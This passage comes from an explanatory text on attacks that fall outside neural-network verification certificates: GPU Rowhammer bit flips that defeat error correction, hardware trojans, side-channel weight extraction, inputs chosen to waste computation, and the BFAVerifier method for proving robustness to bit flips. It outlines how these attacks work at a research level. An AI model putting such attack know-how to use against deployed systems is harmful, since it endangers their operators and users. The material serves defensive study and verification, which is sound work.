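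Floating-point weights are fragile because of the exponent, which sets a number's scale. In the 16-bit format, switching on the top bit of the exponent multiplies a weight by 65,536, so 0.05 becomes about 3,300. Two of the four flips that Lin and colleagues tried on the classifiers hit this bit. The other two hit less significant digits and hardly changed the accuracy. The figures above are the worst results from 50 attempts per network, but with one of the damaging flips, eight attempts on average were enough to remove 99% of a network's accuracy. None of the flips hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so networks in that format were not seriously damaged.

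The attack's two main requirements are that the attacker can run programs on the same graphics processor as the victim, as customers of a cloud service sometimes can, and that error-correcting memory is off. An aircraft computer that runs no outside software would not meet the first requirement.

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each block of data. The usual kind corrects one flipped bit per block and detects two. It would have stopped GPUHammer, and NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence. It uses about 6.5% of the A6000's memory and slows machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10%.

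That defence is no longer enough on some cards. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards with error correction off. On the A6000, the rate rose from 16 per gigabyte with GPUHammer to about 114,000. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same 16-byte block:

- With two flips, the memory detects an error that it cannot correct, and the processor soon stops every program running on it. On the A6000 with error correction on, this happened about once an hour.
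- With three flips, the memory can mistake the error for a single flip, "correct" the wrong bit and carry on with corrupted data. This happened once in the same tests, compared with 94 errors of the detectable kind.

Lin and colleagues used both kinds of error to take full control of the host computer. They did not test the effect on a neural network's accuracy, but an attacker with that much control can replace the network or its output directly and does not need to flip weights.

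The attack failed on the tested cards that used high-bandwidth memory, the related GDDR6X type, or newer versions of the A6000's memory type. Possible defences include stronger error-correcting codes, alarms triggered by a sudden rise in corrected errors, and memory that counts how often a program accesses each row. On 21 August 2026, NVIDIA issued a security notice about the attack, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

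Some defences do not depend on the memory chip. A cloud provider can give each customer a separate part of the memory, which keeps an attacker's rows away from the victim's. The program running the network can also periodically compute a checksum of the network's weights and reload them if it has changed. After a successful check, the certificate applies to the weights in memory again, but the network may have given wrong outputs since the previous check.

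### Hardware trojans

A hardware trojan is a malicious circuit that someone adds to a chip during its design or manufacture. It usually stays inactive until a particular trigger appears. For example, a trojan could make a chip that is supposed to multiply y by 3 multiply it by 67 when y is exactly 4.7311, and work correctly for every other value.

Zombori and colleagues built their backdoors into the network's weights, where a careful reviewer could at least look for them. A hardware trojan leaves the weights in memory correct, and every checksum matches. A verifier analyses the network file and assumes that the hardware multiplies correctly, so it cannot detect the fault. Random tests of the chip would almost certainly miss a trigger this specific. Running the network on chips from two independent suppliers and comparing the outputs would reveal the trojan when it acts, unless both chips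 contain the same one.

### Side channels

Some attacks observe the hardware without changing it. They use side channels, which are physical effects of a calculation, such as its power use, duration or electromagnetic emissions, that reveal something about the numbers involved.

Suppose an observer knows that y is 5 and wants to find the weight on y. The chip computes 15 (1111 in binary) if the weight is 3, and 10 (1010) if it is 2. Many chips use slightly more power to handle a number with more ones in it, so the two weights produce different power readings. Timing can also reveal inputs. If a program skips some work whenever a ReLU is off, the small network's running time shows whether x + y is above 8.

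Every output stays correct while someone measures the chip. For example, f(5, 4) is 21 either way. A property of the form "f(x) lies in Y" depends only on the function, and the same function can run on a chip that leaks information or on one that does not, so checking an output property cannot reveal a side channel.

Researchers have recovered a network's weights by taking physical measurements of the hardware that runs it. *BarraCUDA* (2023) describes recovering weights and biases from the electromagnetic emissions of a graphics processor of the kind built into small devices, and *Guess My Weight* (2026) describes recovering a 32-bit weight from power measurements. *Kraken* (2026) also studies electromagnetic attacks that use signals measured at a distance from the chip. Attackers can also try to recover the network's design or its inputs, such as private images.

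Copying an entire network is much harder than recovering a few weights. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) simulates an unrealistically strong attacker whose measurements contain no noise. This attacker needs fewer than ten measured runs to recover a key for AES, a standard encryption method, but can need more than 150,000 to recover the exact weights of even a simple network.

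Two features of neural networks cause most of the difficulty. Values tend to vary less from one input to the next in deeper layers, so the attacker has less variation to compare. Rounding also hides small differences between weights. In the 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart, so two slightly different weights can give the same sum and the same measurement.

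An approximate copy is easier to get and often good enough for the attacker. In the noise-free simulation, 5,000 runs were enough to copy an image classifier with eight layers and 20,000 were enough for one with 11, but 200,000 were too few for one with 21. With realistic noise, recovering the first layer alone took more than ten million runs. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that exact recovery of a full network under realistic conditions is still unsolved.

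A sound certificate still holds inside its region after an attacker steals a copy of the network. But certificates usually cover small regions, and the attacker can use the copy to search everywhere else for harmful inputs without accessing the real system.

Protection has to come from the chip or the program, for example from shielding or adding random variation to the calculation. *Double Strike* (2026) breaks one such defence, which relies on approximate calculation.

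### Inputs that waste energy or time

The attacker ReluVal considers can choose any input in the box, including one selected for the energy or time it takes to process. An output property does not cover this attack, even though it works only through the input, because the output may still be correct.

An attacker has little opportunity to slow the ACAS Xu networks or raise their energy use by choosing particular inputs, because these networks perform the same multiplications for every input. The exception is hardware that saves energy by skipping zeros, where an input that activates many neurons uses more energy. Computation varies much more in other designs. An early-exit network stops at an intermediate layer once one score is far enough ahead of the others, so an input that keeps the scores close together makes it run every layer. A language model generates its answer one token at a time,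 so a prompt that leads to a long answer takes more computation. In a drone, a correct advisory can be as dangerous as a wrong one if it arrives too late.

Verification can help if the property refers to the network's internal values. If a verifier proves that, for every input in X, the leading score at the first exit is far enough ahead of the others for the network to stop there, then no input in X can make the network run its later layers. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB can express such a property because its queries may include internal values. The proof limits only the number of layers that run, so engineers still have to measure how long each layer takes on the real hardware.

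### Letting the weights vary

A verifier can give weights intervals instead of fixed values, just as it does for inputs, and compute bounds that hold for every combination of weights and inputs within those intervals.

In the small network, suppose the weight on y may be anywhere from 2.9 to 3.1. Since y is positive, the largest f comes from the largest weight. At (6, 5), it is

2 × 6 + 3.1 × 5 − 3 = 24.5,

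so f ≤ 25 holds for every weight in the interval. Each increase of 0.1 in the weight raises the maximum by 0.5, and the property therefore holds for errors of up to 0.2.

The margin is smaller when several weights vary at once. If each of the four input weights may be wrong by up to d, the worst case has larger weights in h1 and smaller ones in h2, which gives a maximum of 24 + 22d. The property then holds only for d up to about 0.045.

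The same idea applies to physical imperfections. In *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks With Device Mismatch Variations*, Abu-Haeyeh, Bartelsmeier and colleagues studied circuits that represent numbers as electric currents. No two transistors are manufactured exactly alike, so each neuron's current differs a little from its intended value, roughly in proportion to that value. They modelled this by multiplying each neuron's result by 1 + αε, where ε can be anything from −1 to 1 and α sets the size of the largest error. They used a larger α for the first layer than for later ones, and computed bounds that hold for every ε.

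For a network that recognises handwritten digits, ordinary circuit simulations took about 45 hours, while computing the bounds took less than a second. With the widest error range tested, the bounds contained 99.99% of the simulated outputs. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues based the error range on the spread of the simulations, so an unusually bad chip could have errors outside it. The method covers only manufacturing variation, and an attacker could make changes outside that range.

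### BFAVerifier

Bit flips are harder to cover because they make a weight jump from one value to another. An interval from 3 to 67 would include the flip in the small network, but it would also include every weight in between. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced BFAVerifier, which handles these jumps for networks that store each weight and bias as a 4-bit or 8-bit integer.

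The program assumes that an attacker can alter any one weight or bias by flipping up to n of its bits, and the tests used n = 1, 2 and 4. For an ACAS Xu network with 8-bit storage, there are 106,440 possible single flips. With up to four flips in the same weight or bias, there are about 2.2 million altered networks. To avoid checking each one separately, BFAVerifier deals with each weight or bias as follows:

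1. List the values it could have after the allowed flips.
2. Enclose the values that are zero or positive in one interval and the negative ones in another.
3. Treat the weight or bias as a symbol that may take any value in the interval, and compute bounds on the outputs for every input in X.
4. If the bounds do not prove the property, split the interval in half, shrink each half to the values it has to cover, and try again.
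5. If the bounds still fail for a single value, pass the weight or bias to an exact solver.

Step 3 adapts DeepPoly's pair of lines around each unstable ReLU. A ReLU's output h is never negative, so if its weight w lies between p and q, then

p × h ≤ w × h ≤ q × h.

If p and q are both positive, the verifier multiplies the lower line for h by p and the upper line by q. An interval containing both positive and negative weights gives much looser bounds, so step 2 separates the positive weights from the negative ones.

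If a single bit flip changes the weight 3 in the small network, the positive interval is [1, 67]. The bounds fail to prove that this interval is safe, and repeated splitting eventually leaves [1, 3] and the single value 7, among others. With a slope of 1 for the lower line of h2, the bounds prove that [1, 3] is safe. They fail for 7, which is unsafe because f can then reach 44.

The exact solver takes all the weights and biases that remain unproved. Its equations contain an on/off variable for each possible altered value and require exactly one of these variables to be on. The solver either finds a harmful flip and an input that triggers it, or proves that none exists. For ReLU networks, the combined method is sound and complete, but the exact step can take a very long time because the problem is NP-complete.

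Analysing the flips together takes much less computation than analysing every altered network separately. In tests on samples of the weights and biases in 8-bit digit classifiers, computing BFAVerifier's bounds took about 15 hours of GPU time, compared with 488 hours for the separate analyses. The two approaches proved nearly the same set of weights and biases safe.

### How often the proofs succeed

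For ACAS Xu, Zhang and colleagues used retrained versions of the networks, because DeepPoly could prove few of the properties on the originals. They chose 55 combinations of a network and a property that DeepPoly could prove with no flips, and tested each with the three values of n. Of the 165 resulting problems, BFAVerifier proved 14 and ran out of time on 18. In the other 133, about four in five, it found a flip in a single weight or bias that made the property fail.

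Flipping bits in most weights and biases does no harm, however. For φ5, the property that requires a strong right turn, the bounds alone proved 98% of them safe. BFAVerifier still found a harmful flip in 20 of the 21 problems, because one vulnerable weight is enough to break the property. Developers can use the list of unproved weights and biases, about 270 per network for φ5, to decide which ones to protect, so the list may be more useful than a verdict on the whole network.

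Larger digit classifiers were more robust to a single bit flip. With 8-bit weights, one flip and no change to the image, BFAVerifier proved robustness in 51 of 120 problems for networks with 10 to 50 neurons per layer and disproved it in the other 69. For two networks with 100 neurons per layer, it proved robustness in all 40 problems. Proofs became harder when both the image and the weights could vary. With 4-bit weights, up to four flips and pixel changes of up to 4, BFAVerifier proved robustness in 22 of 40 problems for the larger networks, disproved it in 2 and ran out of time on 16.

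Zhang and colleagues did not test networks with floating-point weights. Flipping one bit can turn a 32-bit weight of 0.078125 into about 2.7 × 10³⁷, so they expect that attackers could almost always break such networks and that searching for harmful flips would be more useful than attempting a proof. Integer storage limits the damage, because an 8-bit weight always stays between −128 and 127 times a fixed step size.

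### Faults outside the model

The assumption that only one weight or bias changes now looks weak for some hardware. An ACAS Xu network with 8-bit weights takes up about 13 kilobytes. At GPUHammer's rate of 16 flips per gigabyte, the chance that this much memory contains a vulnerable bit is about 1 in 5,000. At the highest rate in the GPUThor tests, it would contain about five vulnerable bits, if such bits are evenly spread and error correction is off.

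To cover changes to any two weights or biases, a verifier would have to consider about 88 million pairs for each ACAS Xu network. Zhang and colleagues leave this for future work. A verifier could instead let every weight vary at once, but intervals wide enough to include bit flips would make the bounds useless.

Faults can also occur outside the weights. Some attacks disturb the circuit that computes the activation function, so a ReLU gives the wrong result even when every weight is correct. Language models keep intermediate results from earlier text in memory to avoid recomputing them. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) points out that this stored data is exposed to the same memory faults. A verifier could add an interval for each such value, but only if someone has anticipated the fault and can bound its size. No useful bound exists for an attacker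 who controls the whole computer and can set the output to anything.

A certificate does not cover side channels, however many hardware faults its model includes. Even a proof that allows for altered weights is only about the network's outputs, and an observer can measure the hardware's electromagnetic emissions with an antenna without changing those outputs.
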